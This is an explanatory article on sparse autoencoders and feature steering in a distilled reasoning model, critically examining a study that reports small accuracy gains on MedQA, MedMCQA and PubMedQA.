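# Steering sparse autoencoder features in a medical question-answering model: method, strengths and how to read the accuracy effects

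## The model, the autoencoder and the question sets

Researchers use feature steering to test what the internal parts of a language model do. They find a pattern in the model's internal activity that seems to represent a concept, strengthen that pattern while the model writes, and look at how the text changes. They usually find such patterns with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that breaks the model's activity into many separate features. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) applied the technique to medical questions in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*. In an open model with 8 billion parameters, they boosted features they had linked to reasoning and reported that accuracy on MedQA, a set of American licensing-exam questions, rose from 0.568 to 0.597.

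If pushing an internal feature raises a model's medical exam score, the feature may carry a piece of the model's reasoning, and strengthening it may improve the answers. But a rise of three points might also be luck, the effect of a longer answer, or something that almost any push of that size would produce. Separately, the exam may not measure reasoning very well. Judging these possibilities requires knowing what the researchers pushed, inside which model, and what the questions look like.

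### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are made of a stack of layers. Each token has its own vector, a long list of numbers, that passes through the layers in order. Each layer uses these vectors to compute an output for each token, which it adds to that token's vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into probabilities for the next token.

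Layers pass information on by addition, so a researcher can intervene by adding a vector halfway through the model. Every later layer then receives that vector as part of its input.

The medical study's model builds on Llama 3, an open model from Meta. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Most of those numbers don't have a meaning of their own, such as fever or negation. In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) explain that a concept such as heart failure spreads across many units and each unit takes part in many concepts, which is called superposition.

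A toy case shows how such an arrangement can work. Suppose a network has only two numbers per token but three concepts to store. It can give each concept a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. When one concept is present, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero leaves only the correct concept. When two concepts are present, both of their readings drop to 0.5, and when all three are present, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. The method therefore depends on few concepts being present at a time, which is a fair assumption for most text. An observer also can't learn much from either of the two numbers alone.

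### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The job of an SAE is to recover directions like these from the model's activity, without a list of concepts to start from. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, whose method the medical study follows, write it as an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the residual-stream vector x by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies σ, the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. The result, f, has one entry per feature. Entry f_i is the activation of feature i, or how strongly it fires on this token. The decoder then builds x̂, an approximation of x. Each column of W_dec has as many entries as x and is the decoder direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, sums the results, and adds the constant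 vector b_dec.

Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to make this quantity small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖W_dec,i‖

The squared error on the left penalizes differences between x and its copy x̂. Because there are many more features than numbers in x, this term alone would allow endless ways to copy x, with no reason for any of them to be readable. The sum on the right is a sparsity penalty that adds to the loss for every active feature, so training settles on copies that use few of them. A higher λ leads to fewer active features but a worse copy. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty by halving all the activations and doubling the lengths of all the directions, which would leave x̂ unchanged.

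The autoencoder produces a dictionary of unnamed directions, or features. People name them afterwards, usually by reading the passages that activate each one most strongly, and they can disagree. In an example from Metzger and colleagues, a feature fires on "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", and one physician might label it myocardial infarction while another might label it unstable angina.

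### The model and the training recipe

Liu and colleagues worked with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek-AI made this model by distillation, training a Llama model on text from the much larger R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how R1 was trained largely by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it mainly for correct final answers. R1 came to write long reasoning traces before answering, in which it checked steps and tried other routes. The distilled model keeps Llama's architecture and also writes a reasoning trace before its final answer.

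*DeepSeek-R1* lists no medical category among the roughly 800,000 supervised examples that the company compiled, and three quarters of them are mathematics and code. The small model's medical knowledge therefore probably comes mostly from Llama's original training. Steering along one direction adds no facts, so if it raises a medical score, it must have changed how the model uses what it already has or how it writes its answers. Liu and colleagues chose the model because its weights are open, it reasons well for its size, and experiments on it are affordable. It is far from the strongest model available; OpenAI's o1 scored 95% on the same MedQA test.

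Galichin and colleagues trained the SAE on the residual stream at the output of layer 19, about 60% of the way through the model. They chose this layer on the grounds that models hold most of their knowledge around that depth. The SAE has 65,536 features, sixteen times the 4,096 numbers in each residual-stream vector. They trained it on 1 billion tokens, half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and half from OpenThoughts-114k, a set of R1's reasoning traces on mathematics, science, code and puzzles. After training, an average of 86 features, about one in 760, were active on each token, and the SAE's copies accounted for 68.5% of the variance in the original vectors.

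Galichin and colleagues consider this reconstruction reliable. It still misses nearly a third of the variation, so the 65,536 features don't capture everything the model represents at layer 19. This is less of a problem for steering, because the researcher adds a feature's decoder direction to the original vector rather than to the reconstruction, so whatever the SAE missed stays in the vector.

Liu and colleagues trained their own SAE on the same layer instead of reusing this one. They used the same two public collections and added traces that R1 had written for questions in MedQA's training set, keeping only those that led to the correct answer. This filter only changes which text the SAE learns to copy, and the SAE gets no signal about right and wrong. The added traces matter because a dictionary learned from chat logs and mathematics might have few features suited to a patient's history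 and lab results. They also tilt the dictionary toward MedQA. As Liu and colleagues point out, the training and test questions are different, but they come from the same pool. One purpose of the other two question sets was to see whether any benefit carried over.

Because the medical article uses a newly trained SAE, its feature 4395 has no connection with feature 4395 in Galichin's SAE, and the figures of 86 and 68.5% describe only Galichin's. The body of the article doesn't report equivalent figures for the new SAE or the size of its dictionary. The feature numbers it mentions run up to 56,984, which would be consistent with a dictionary of 65,536 features.

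### The three question sets

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, assembled MedQA from real and mock medical board exams. The English part has 12,723 questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, averaging about 117 tokens each. In most evaluations, including this one, "MedQA" refers to that part. One question describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days. It gives his sexual history, a trip to Cancun, his diabetes, his mother's arthritis, his vital signs and his urine tests, which show white blood cells although the culture is negative. The options for the most likely cause are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, which is correct, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis. Much of the work in answering is deciding which details to ignore.

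MedMCQA's questions come from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests for them, and average about 13 tokens (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022). An invented example in the same style is "Deficiency of which vitamin causes pellagra?", with thiamine, riboflavin, niacin (the correct answer) and pyridoxine as the options. Pal and colleagues count more than ten types of reasoning in the set, including diagnosis, comparison and arithmetic, but questions this short contain less information to sort through than MedQA cases do. The subject mix also differs from that of an American licensing exam. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) gives a breakdown in which dentistry makes up almost a fifth of the test questions.

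In *PubMedQA*, the model gets the evidence along with the question. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) built the dataset from research articles whose titles are questions. They removed the conclusion from each abstract and had annotators answer yes, no or maybe. One item asks whether statins before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation afterwards. The abstract reports atrial fibrillation in 16% of patients on statins and 33% of the others (p = 0.005), so the answer is yes. The task is closer to reading a results section than to recalling medical knowledge, but it isn't trivial, since a human annotator who answered without seeing the conclusion scored 78%.

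| | MedQA (English) | MedMCQA | PubMedQA (expert-labelled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | One of four options | One of four options | Yes, no or maybe |
| Training questions | 10,178 | 182,822 | 500, for cross-validation |
| Development questions | 1,272 | 4,183 | None separate |
| Test questions | 1,273 | 6,150 | 500 |
| Score without any skill | 25% by guessing | 25% by guessing | 55% by always answering yes |

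These sizes come from the papers that introduced the sets, and later work agrees with them. One sentence in the MedMCQA paper swaps the development and test sizes, but the paper's table of statistics gives them as above, and *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* used the full 6,150 questions. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, still includes MedMCQA. For PubMedQA, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) confirms that the public leaderboard uses the 500-question test set, which is half of the 1,000 questions with expert labels.

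MedMCQA also separates training from test questions more strictly than MedQA does. MedQA splits its deduplicated questions at random, so a test question can resemble a training question from the same exam bank. MedMCQA takes its training set from mock tests and its development and test sets from two different real exams, and it leaves out evaluation questions worded much like another question. It also filters out questions that depend on an image or table. Some MedQA questions still have this problem.

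Liu and colleagues say they used all 1,273 MedQA test questions. The body of their article gives no count for the other two sets, which matters because one percentage point is about 61 questions in a test of 6,150 but 5 in a test of 500.

### Correlation and intervention

An SAE by itself yields correlations. Someone runs text through the model, sees that a feature fires on passages about, say, weighing two diagnoses, and names it accordingly. The name can mislead in at least two ways. First, the feature may respond to something that merely accompanies the topic, such as the word "however" or the start of a new paragraph. Reading more passages can help with this if the reader looks for ones where one appears without the other. Second, the feature may track the topic while the later layers make no use of it. Reading more passages can't reveal this, because they show only when the feature fires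 and not what happens as a result.

Intervention can test whether a feature affects the model's answers. The model runs twice on the same questions with the same weights, once untouched and once with extra activation on the feature. Any difference in the answers comes from the added activation, apart from any randomness in how the model picks its words. Galichin and colleagues therefore treat their steering experiments as causal evidence that goes beyond the activation patterns that led them to the features. In the medical study, Liu and colleagues preferred SAEs to attention analysis and probing classifiers (small models trained to detect a concept from the activations) because researchers can change an SAE feature as well as observe it.

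Steering can show that pushing on a feature changes the model's output, but the feature's name is still a human guess. Similarly, a doctor whose patients recover faster after taking a pill than untreated patients do can't credit the active ingredient without a placebo group. Metzger and colleagues also caution that SAE features in medicine can suggest hypotheses about how a model reached its output but do not establish that the output is correct or safe. A large enough push can also take the residual stream to values that no ordinary text would produce, where the model's behavior may reveal little about what the feature does in normal use.

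## How a feature is steered and what a strength of 2 or 4 means

The size of a steering change depends on how the researcher applies it and on the unit of strength. Steering papers use the same small numbers for very different amounts, so a "strength of 2" means little without its formula.

### One steered forward pass

Galichin and colleagues write the push like this:

x′ = x + γ · f_max · W_dec,i

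Here x is one token's residual-stream vector at the output of layer 19, W_dec,i is the decoder direction of feature i, and γ is the strength. The maximum activation, f_max, is the largest value feature i reaches on a reference corpus, a subset of OpenThoughts-114k. The product γ · f_max · W_dec,i is the same for every token, so the researcher can compute it once, before the model reads any question.

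The model runs as usual up to layer 19. A few lines of code then add the precomputed vector to the token's vector and pass the sum, x′, through the remaining dozen or so layers, and the model picks a token. The code adds the same vector at the same layer each time the model processes a new token, so it does this 1,500 times over a reasoning trace of 1,500 tokens. The weights never change, and removing the code restores the original model.

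The effects of the pushes accumulate. A mechanism called attention lets the later layers also draw on the vectors of earlier tokens, which the code has already pushed. Every token the model picks also becomes part of the text it continues from, so a small change in probabilities at one point can lead to a very different trace. For example, if a push makes the model write "Wait" where it would otherwise have given its answer, it may go on for several hundred more tokens.

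Researchers also differ in which tokens they push. Galichin and colleagues changed the activations while the model generated its response. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the push to the whole prompt, including the question. The paper's limitations section suggests that pushing only the response tokens could give cleaner results, because steering the prompt also changes how the model processes the question. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) describes a push at the final token only. In a MedQA question, the choice of tokens determines whether the push affects how the model processes the patient's history before it has written anything.

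### Three ways to raise an activation

A researcher can add a fixed amount, or bias, to the feature's activation. Because the decoder only multiplies and adds, a bias of b on feature i changes the SAE's output by b times that feature's decoder direction:

W_dec (f + b · e_i) + b_dec = x̂ + b · W_dec,i

Here e_i is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else. If the researcher applies this change to the original vector x, the result is x + b · W_dec,i, so adding a bias to the activation is the same intervention as adding a vector to the residual stream.

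This holds only if the bias is added after the ReLU. Suppose a feature's encoder value is −3 before the ReLU. Adding a bias of 2 at that point raises it to −1, so the ReLU still returns zero and the bias has no effect.

Adding a multiple of the maximum activation is the same operation as adding a raw bias b, with b = γ · f_max. The choice between them matters when a study steers several features with different maximums. If one feature has a maximum of 5 and another a maximum of 50, a raw bias of 2 is 40% of the first maximum but only 4% of the second. A γ of 2 adds 10 to the first and 100 to the second, which is twice the maximum in both cases.

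The effect of a raw bias also depends on the length of the feature's decoder direction, which the training loss does not determine. If the direction were twice as long and the feature's activations half as large, a bias of 2 would push twice as far, while f_max · W_dec,i would stay the same. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) removes this ambiguity by rescaling each direction to length 1 and multiplying the activation by the original length.

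Clamping sets the activation to a chosen value, whatever it was before. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, take this method from Templeton and colleagues. With a clamp value of α, their procedure simplifies to:

x′ = x + (α − f_i(x)) · W_dec,i

Clamping raises the activation most on tokens where the feature is inactive, and less as the natural activation approaches α. If the activation is already above α, clamping lowers it. A researcher trying to strengthen a feature might therefore weaken it in the passages where it is most active. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* uses addition to avoid these reversals.

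An example with three numbers per token shows how much the methods can differ. Let x = (6, 0, 8), which has length 10. The feature's direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The feature's current activation is 1, and its maximum activation is 5.

| Meaning of "strength 2" | Units added along the direction | Resulting vector | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, for comparison | 0 | (6, 0, 8) | 10.0 |
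| Raw bias of 2 | 2 | (6, 1.2, 9.6) | 11.4 |
| Add twice the maximum | 10 | (6, 6, 16) | 18.1 |
| Clamp to twice the maximum | 9 | (6, 5.4, 15.2) | 17.2 |

The raw bias turns the vector by about 8 degrees, and adding twice the maximum turns it by about 25. The clamp has nearly the same effect as adding twice the maximum only because the feature was barely active. On a token where the activation was already 5, adding twice the maximum would still add 10 units, but the clamp would add 5.

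### The part the autoencoder misses

All three versions above keep the original vector x and change it along one direction. A researcher could also replace x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and push that instead. This would remove a large part of the model's activity at every token, even with no push, because the reconstruction is incomplete. Galichin's SAE misses nearly a third of the variance, and Templeton and colleagues report that theirs explain at least 65%.

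Suppose the SAE rebuilds (6, 0, 8) as (5, 0, 7). Adding a 10-unit push of (0, 6, 8) to the reconstruction gives (5, 6, 15), which differs from the original vector by (−1, 6, 7). A difference in accuracy between this steered model and the ordinary one would therefore mix the effect of the push with the effect of the information lost in the reconstruction.

The baseline therefore has to pass through the SAE too, with the strength set to zero. Even then, losing a third of the variance can damage the model, so steering that improves on this baseline may only have repaired some of the damage. Jørgensen and Hansen avoid the problem by computing the reconstruction error, x − x̂, before they edit the activation, and adding it back afterwards. With no edit, their procedure returns x exactly, so the ordinary model is the right baseline.

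### Units of strength

A steering coefficient is hard to judge without knowing the length of the vectors it changes. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses coefficients from −2,000 to 1,000 on directions of length 1. In a model from the Qwen family, the vectors being changed have an average length of 1,577 across the prompt and about 840 across the text the model generates. A coefficient of 1,000 therefore adds a vector about 63% as long as the average in the prompt and 119% as long as the average in the response.

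At the other extreme, Templeton and colleagues rescale the activations before training so that their average squared length equals the number of entries. With 4,096 entries, a typical vector would have a length of 64. Adding a unit direction at a raw strength of 2 would add a vector about 3% as long.

Steering strength can also be set in relative units. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) compares three ways to set it: a fixed strength, a strength scaled to the size of the residual stream, and a strength chosen to change the encoder's value for the feature, before the activation function, by a set amount. Scaling to the residual stream got the best average score from a language model acting as judge, but fixed strengths often produced more large changes in the text. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses strengths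 of 2, 5 and 10 standard deviations, and also reports results for strengths scaled by the maximum activation.

The maximum activation has weaknesses as a unit of steering strength. It is a single extreme value, so one odd passage can set it, and a larger sample of text can only raise it. It also depends on the corpus. A feature that fires mainly on clinical text may have a low maximum on a corpus of mathematics and code, and the same γ would then steer it less strongly.

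The feature's highest recorded activation is also a very high reference point, since most features are inactive on most tokens. A strength of 2 (γ = 2) adds twice that value at every token, which is far outside the feature's normal range even if the model still writes fluently.

Two features can also respond differently to the same steering strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) defines a feature's steerability as the smallest coefficient that produces a fixed change in behavior, and argues that the arrangement of the decoder directions predicts it. Steering along a direction with many close neighbors also moves the vector along those neighbors. In an illustration with two features, the one with many close neighbors crosses the threshold for refusing a request at a much smaller coefficient than the isolated one. Applying one strength to every feature may therefore steer some too weakly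 and others too strongly, and a feature that does nothing at strength 2 might have worked at 5.

Steering several features together increases the total push further. If their directions are at right angles, the combined push grows with the square root of the number of features. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* includes a set of three nearly perpendicular features in a Gemma model. Their combined direction is 1.72 times as long as a single one, close to the square root of three. The directions in a Qwen set overlap somewhat and have a combined length of 1.91, so pushing that whole set at 500 was comparable in size to pushing one feature at 1,000.

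### Why effects rise and then fall

A very small push usually has no visible effect, because the text changes only if the model picks a different token. This happens when the push moves a different token to the top of the ranking or, if the model samples at random, shifts the probabilities enough to change which token is sampled. A larger push changes more of these choices, which can improve accuracy if the feature helps with the task.

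A large enough push leaves little room for the rest of the vector, because each layer of a Llama model rescales its input vectors to a standard size. In the example above, the first entry of x is 6, and steering doesn't change it. That entry is 0.60 of the vector's length without steering, 0.33 after a push of 10 units, 0.22 after 20 units and 0.11 after 50 units. If the entry carried the patient's age, the later layers would receive a weaker version of it as the push grew.

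Overlap between directions makes this worse. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 65,536 directions can't all be at right angles. If two unit directions have a cosine of 0.3, a push of 2 along one moves the vector by 0.6 along the other, which may be too little to matter, but a push of 50 moves it by 15. At high strengths, the researcher is in effect steering many features besides the chosen one. Anthropic also warns that adding a constant may produce internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model, which the later layers never learned to handle.

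The effects of stronger steering are also somewhat less predictable. In one group of 756 cases in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, an attribution score had the same sign as the steering effect in 753 cases at a strength of 2 standard deviations and in 712 at 10. In a second group of 380 cases, there was almost no decline.

As steering strength increases, the concept can keep getting stronger in the text while the text gets worse. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods that Jørgensen and Hansen used, gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the target concept, follows the instruction, and is in fluent English. It combines the ratings with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero, even if the response is full of the concept. The best total tends to come at intermediate strengths, because the concept is missing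 at low strengths and the other two ratings fall sharply at high ones.

The best clamp value may differ between features, so Jørgensen and Hansen searched for it feature by feature. They tried 20 values from 100 to 575 and generated 20 responses at each. They chose the value using some of the responses and measured performance on the rest, so that the choice wouldn't inflate the score. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage". Their features steered much better than earlier AxBench results had suggested, but prompting the model still worked better.

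An early evaluation by Anthropic, from October 2024, measured that damage across a range of strengths. The researchers steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. Most of the features concerned social bias, political views or neutrality. For each feature, they measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, at nine steering factors from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range.

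The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) reports a similar range on PubMedQA for most of the features. It also shows how steering changes the text, using a prompt that asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse and a feature for awareness of gender bias. With no steering, the model offered several completions, some with "she" and some with "he". At a factor of 5, it wrote one sentence with "she" and added a comment on the history of the profession. At 12, it ignored the request and rambled about men and women in elementary teaching.

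Anthropic reported that accuracy stayed roughly the same under moderate steering, in the middle of this curve. It did not report an improvement, which is unsurprising for features that have little to do with answering medical or academic questions. The estimates were also noisy because the researchers sampled ten responses per question, and accuracy fluctuated even around a factor of zero. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for the fall in accuracy at high strengths than for any rise at moderate ones. Steering could also change other behavior while accuracy stayed roughly the same. As the factor for the gender-bias feature went from −5 to 5, the model's score for age bias rose by 13%.

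A safe range of strengths isn't guaranteed for every feature and model. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes clamping features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to make it refuse harmful requests. The model also refused more harmless requests and scored lower on tests of factual recall and reasoning. It never refused a benchmark question, so refusals don't readily explain the lower scores. Steering doesn't always raise scores either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes a small steering study that found minimal changes on its benchmarks.

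To find a workable range before their main tests, Galichin and colleagues steered a subset of 10 reasoning features at strengths from 1 to 8 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Strengths between 1 and 3 gave the best results, and they used 2 from then on. They note that this agrees with Anthropic's findings, but Anthropic's post gives no unit for its factor, so its 5 and their 3 may be quite different amounts.

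### How the choice of layer matters

Adding the same vector at different layers can have different effects. Layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector added early stays there unless later layers cancel it, and more layers can respond to it. A vector added near the end affects few remaining layers and acts more directly on the choice of the next word. The features also differ, since early layers tend to represent the input words and the last layers the upcoming output. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of their model because they expected to find abstract features there.

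Residual vectors also tend to grow longer with depth because each layer adds its output to them. A raw coefficient that is large relative to the residual vector at layer 10 may be small at layer 30, which is another reason to prefer a unit based on the layer's activations.

Some evidence suggests that the exact layer isn't critical. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their method on layer 32 of a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and steering also worked at layer 17, which they had left out of all tuning. Galichin and colleagues trained extra SAEs on five other layers of the DeepSeek model and looked for features that fired on the same tokens as their reasoning features from layer 19. At layer 15, 39.5% of the reasoning features had a close match, against 24% of randomly chosen features. At layer 21, the figures were 59% and 41%. Similar features therefore exist in nearby layers, but these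 comparisons measured only when the features fire, not whether steering at layer 15 or 21 would change accuracy by the same amount.

### Strengths 2 and 4 in the medical study

Liu and colleagues describe their intervention as adding "a positive bias to the activations of top-performing features", with strengths of 2 and 4, but the body of the article doesn't give the unit. Judging by their titles, the six appendices cover the prompts, the flawed questions, an example question and the analysis of the features, and none describes a steering protocol. The data statement points to the official ReasonScore code, which belongs to Galichin's project, and lists no code for the medical steering runs.

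Taken literally, the phrase describes a raw bias of 2 or 4. This reading also fits the article's citations for the steering step, which are two general papers on activation steering and not Galichin's. However, Liu and colleagues follow Galichin for the layer and the choice of features, and Galichin also settled on a strength of 2.

The length of the reasoning traces suggests that the medical study's strengths are more likely to be multiples of the maximum activation. At a γ of 2, the feature that produced Galichin's longest traces on average lengthened them by 14% to 21%, depending on the benchmark. In the medical study, strength 2 lengthened them by 12% on MedQA, 17% on MedMCQA and 29% on PubMedQA. These similar effects suggest that the steering was roughly similar in size, but this is a guess because the SAE, the features and the questions all differ. If the unit was the maximum activation,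 it's unclear which corpus Liu and colleagues used to measure it.

They also don't say whether they steered features one at a time or together. They ranked features by the model's accuracy after steering, separately for each dataset and strength. That ranking requires a score for each feature, which suggests they steered them one at a time, as Galichin did. The headline accuracy of 0.597 could then be an average over features, the result for the best one, or the result of a separate run with several features at once. The discussion section doesn't settle this, because they list both single-feature and feature-group interventions, on a larger set of annotated errors, as future work. Pushing fifteen perpendicular features equally gives a combined push almost four times as large as pushing one.

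The article also doesn't specify whether steering was applied to the question or only to the response, or whether the SAE's reconstruction error was added back to the steered model's activations. If it wasn't, the baseline must also have run through the SAE for the comparison to isolate the effect of steering.

The missing unit matters less when comparing the two strengths. If the intervention was additive, as the wording implies, strength 4 is exactly twice strength 2 in any unit. MedQA accuracy was 0.597 at strength 2 and 0.589 at strength 4, which would fit a curve that rises and then flattens or falls. Two strengths and a baseline are too few points to locate the peak, and without the unit we can't tell whether strength 2 in this study matches strength 2 in Galichin's.

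## The medical study and the case that its gains show reasoning features at work

In one article, Liu and colleagues checked MedQA for faulty questions, sorted a stronger model's wrong answers into types of error, and steered the 8-billion-parameter model. The steering produced the accuracy gains, and they base their explanation of what the steered features do on the types of error.

### Choosing and steering the features

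The researchers first ranked features with ReasonScore, which measures how strongly a feature fires around a short list of words typical of reasoning. They inspected the 100 highest-scoring features in a dashboard that shows the text each feature fires on and the tokens it makes more or less likely. Two of the researchers, Siru Liu and Jialin Liu, then separately examined the top 15. They read the passages that most activated each feature and looked at its effect on the model's next-token scores, then met to agree on a label for its function.

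The article contains two accounts of how the researchers selected these 15 features. In one passage, they review the features right after ranking them by ReasonScore. In another, they rank features by the model's accuracy after steering, select the top 15, and compare the model's reasoning before and after steering. On the second account, they chose the features partly because steering them had led to high accuracy on the test questions.

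The model then answered the same questions without steering and at strengths 2 and 4, so no condition could score higher because its questions were easier. The researchers found that 26 MedQA questions, about 2% of the test, were faulty, but kept them because they were the same in every condition.

### The accuracy results

| Question set | No steering | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Gain at 2 (points) | Gain at 4 (points) |
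|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.505 | 0.522 | 0.525 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| MedQA | 0.568 | 0.597 | 0.589 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| PubMedQA | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.737 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

On MedQA, these accuracies correspond to about 723 correct answers out of 1,273 without steering, 760 at strength 2 and 750 at strength 4. The headline gain, at strength 2, is about 37 questions, which reduces wrong answers from about 550 to 513, or by one in fifteen. The article does not specify whether the reported accuracy is an average over several features. If it is, the 37 is also an average, and individual features may have gained more or less.

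The gain of 37 correct answers is also a net figure. Steering can break answers as well as fix them, so the model might have corrected 40 answers and spoiled 3, or corrected 150 and spoiled 113. Liu and colleagues don't report the two counts separately. The counts matter for their explanation because a feature that improves reasoning should mostly fix answers, while steering that just disrupts the model's choices would change many answers in both directions.

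On PubMedQA, the gain would be about 15 questions if the study used the standard 500-question test. It would close a little under half of the gap between the unsteered model and the human annotator who scored 78% without seeing the conclusions.

Liu and colleagues report statistically significant gains on MedQA and PubMedQA and "a consistent positive trend" on MedMCQA. In the abstract of their preprint, submitted in December 2025, they had made the stronger claim that steering significantly improved accuracy on all the benchmarks.

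### Which features did best on which questions

If a feature represents something general about reasoning, it should help on more than one kind of question. To check this, Liu and colleagues compared the accuracy rankings for the three question sets and counted how many of the top 5, 10, 15 and 20 features two sets shared.

At strength 4, MedQA and MedMCQA shared 13 of their top 20 features. Four features (10602, 29040, 37660 and 56984) were in the top 20 on all three datasets, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of "robust utility". PubMedQA shared fewer top features with the other two, perhaps because reading an abstract is a different task from answering an exam question.

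How impressive these numbers are depends on how many features they ranked, which they don't state. If they ranked all 100 candidates, two unrelated rankings would share four of their top 20 on average, so 13 would be far more than chance. But if they ranked only 30, two unrelated rankings would share about 13 anyway.

The four features common to all three sets are weaker evidence, even with 100 candidates. MedQA and MedMCQA share 13 features, and an unrelated PubMedQA ranking would include two or three of those by chance, so finding four is not very surprising.

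Similar rankings also don't show that the top features help. If 80 of 100 features damaged the model's answers on every set and the other 20 did nothing, the top 20 would be the same on every set, although none of them improved anything. Even carefully chosen features are likely to include some that do harm. When Galichin and colleagues steered 46 hand-verified features on a set of mathematics problems, 9 raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little or no harmful effect, and 8 lowered it by as much as four points. In the medical study, the overlap between sets was larger at strength 4 than at strength 2. Shared benefits would explain this, but so would shared damage, since stronger steering makes both easier to detect.

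### Types of error in another model's answers

The explanation of what the features do is based on a separate analysis of mistakes by OpenAI's o1, which answered 63 MedQA questions wrongly. Liu and colleagues set aside the 26 faulty questions and studied the remaining 37 errors. The two researchers who later labelled the features read o1's written reasoning in batches of five questions. They noted what had gone wrong, agreed on coding rules, and repeated this until they had covered all 37.

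They settled on four broad categories, most of them divided into narrower types. They then gave the 37 questions to three more models, including DeepSeek-R1, the large model whose output was used to train the steered model. R1 got 14 right and 23 wrong.

| Category | Example of a mistake | o1 errors | DeepSeek-R1 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information synthesis | In a lung cancer case, dwelling on asbestos exposure and neglecting weight loss, anemia and heavy smoking | 11 | 3 |
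| Therapeutic decision | Choosing griseofulvin for a fungal infection when guidelines recommend itraconazole | 11 | 8 |
| Diagnostic reasoning | Overlooking that a tumor which stops stomach acid production also impairs iron absorption | 9 | 8 |
| Foundational principle | Failing to tell lead-time bias from measurement bias | 6 | 4 |

The categories describe what went wrong in the text o1 wrote, but not necessarily in the computation that produced its answer. Liu and colleagues caution that a model's written rationale may not be faithful to its causal reasoning.

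### The five groups of features

Liu and colleagues sorted the 15 features into five groups by function. Some features, such as 56984, belong to more than one group. They give a clinical example, Light's criteria, for only one group, but the models' mistakes on the 37 questions suggest what the features in the other groups would need to do.

Features for cue weighting and distractor suppression are supposed to focus the model on the decisive facts. In the lung cancer case, the model would give more weight to the smoking history and less to the asbestos exposure.

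Protocol alignment moves the model toward the steps that guidelines prescribe. One question was about a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. If the first CT scan is normal, the next step is a CT angiogram to look at the blood vessels, but o1 skipped this step and chose heparin.

Mechanistic grounding means connecting a decision to how the body or a drug works. When asked about a decongestant for seasonal allergies, o1 described a drug that blocks muscarinic receptors, but the right drug stimulates α-adrenergic receptors.

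Features for enforcing rules and criteria make the model apply formal definitions exactly. For example, under Light's criteria, fluid around the lung is an exudate if it meets any one of three cutoffs for protein and the enzyme LDH. A model that follows the rule would check each cutoff instead of judging by overall impression.

The last group, evidence synthesis and question reframing, helps the model work out what a question is really about. One question required linking a deficiency of the antibody IgA to celiac disease, and celiac disease to a lack of certain vitamins. OpenAI's o3-mini instead chose the only option that mentioned antibodies.

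### Matching the groups to the errors

Liu and colleagues matched the feature groups to the error types by comparing their descriptions. They single out two matches as clear: cue weighting with misjudging the importance of clinical features, and protocol alignment with departing from the proper order of diagnostic steps. Mechanistic grounding also has an obvious counterpart in the failure to integrate disease mechanisms.

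If the matches are right, they help explain the accuracy gain. Steering would strengthen habits such as ignoring a distracting detail or checking what the guidelines call for, whose absence leads to typical medical mistakes. The match is also appealing as evidence because Liu and colleagues derived the error types from o1's answers without using the SAE, so agreement between the two analyses could mean that both found something real.

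However, the same two people labeled both the errors and the features. Someone who has spent weeks cataloguing misjudged clues and skipped protocols may well see clue-weighing and protocol-following in a feature's top passages. A stricter test would have physicians who had never seen the error types name the features from the same passages.

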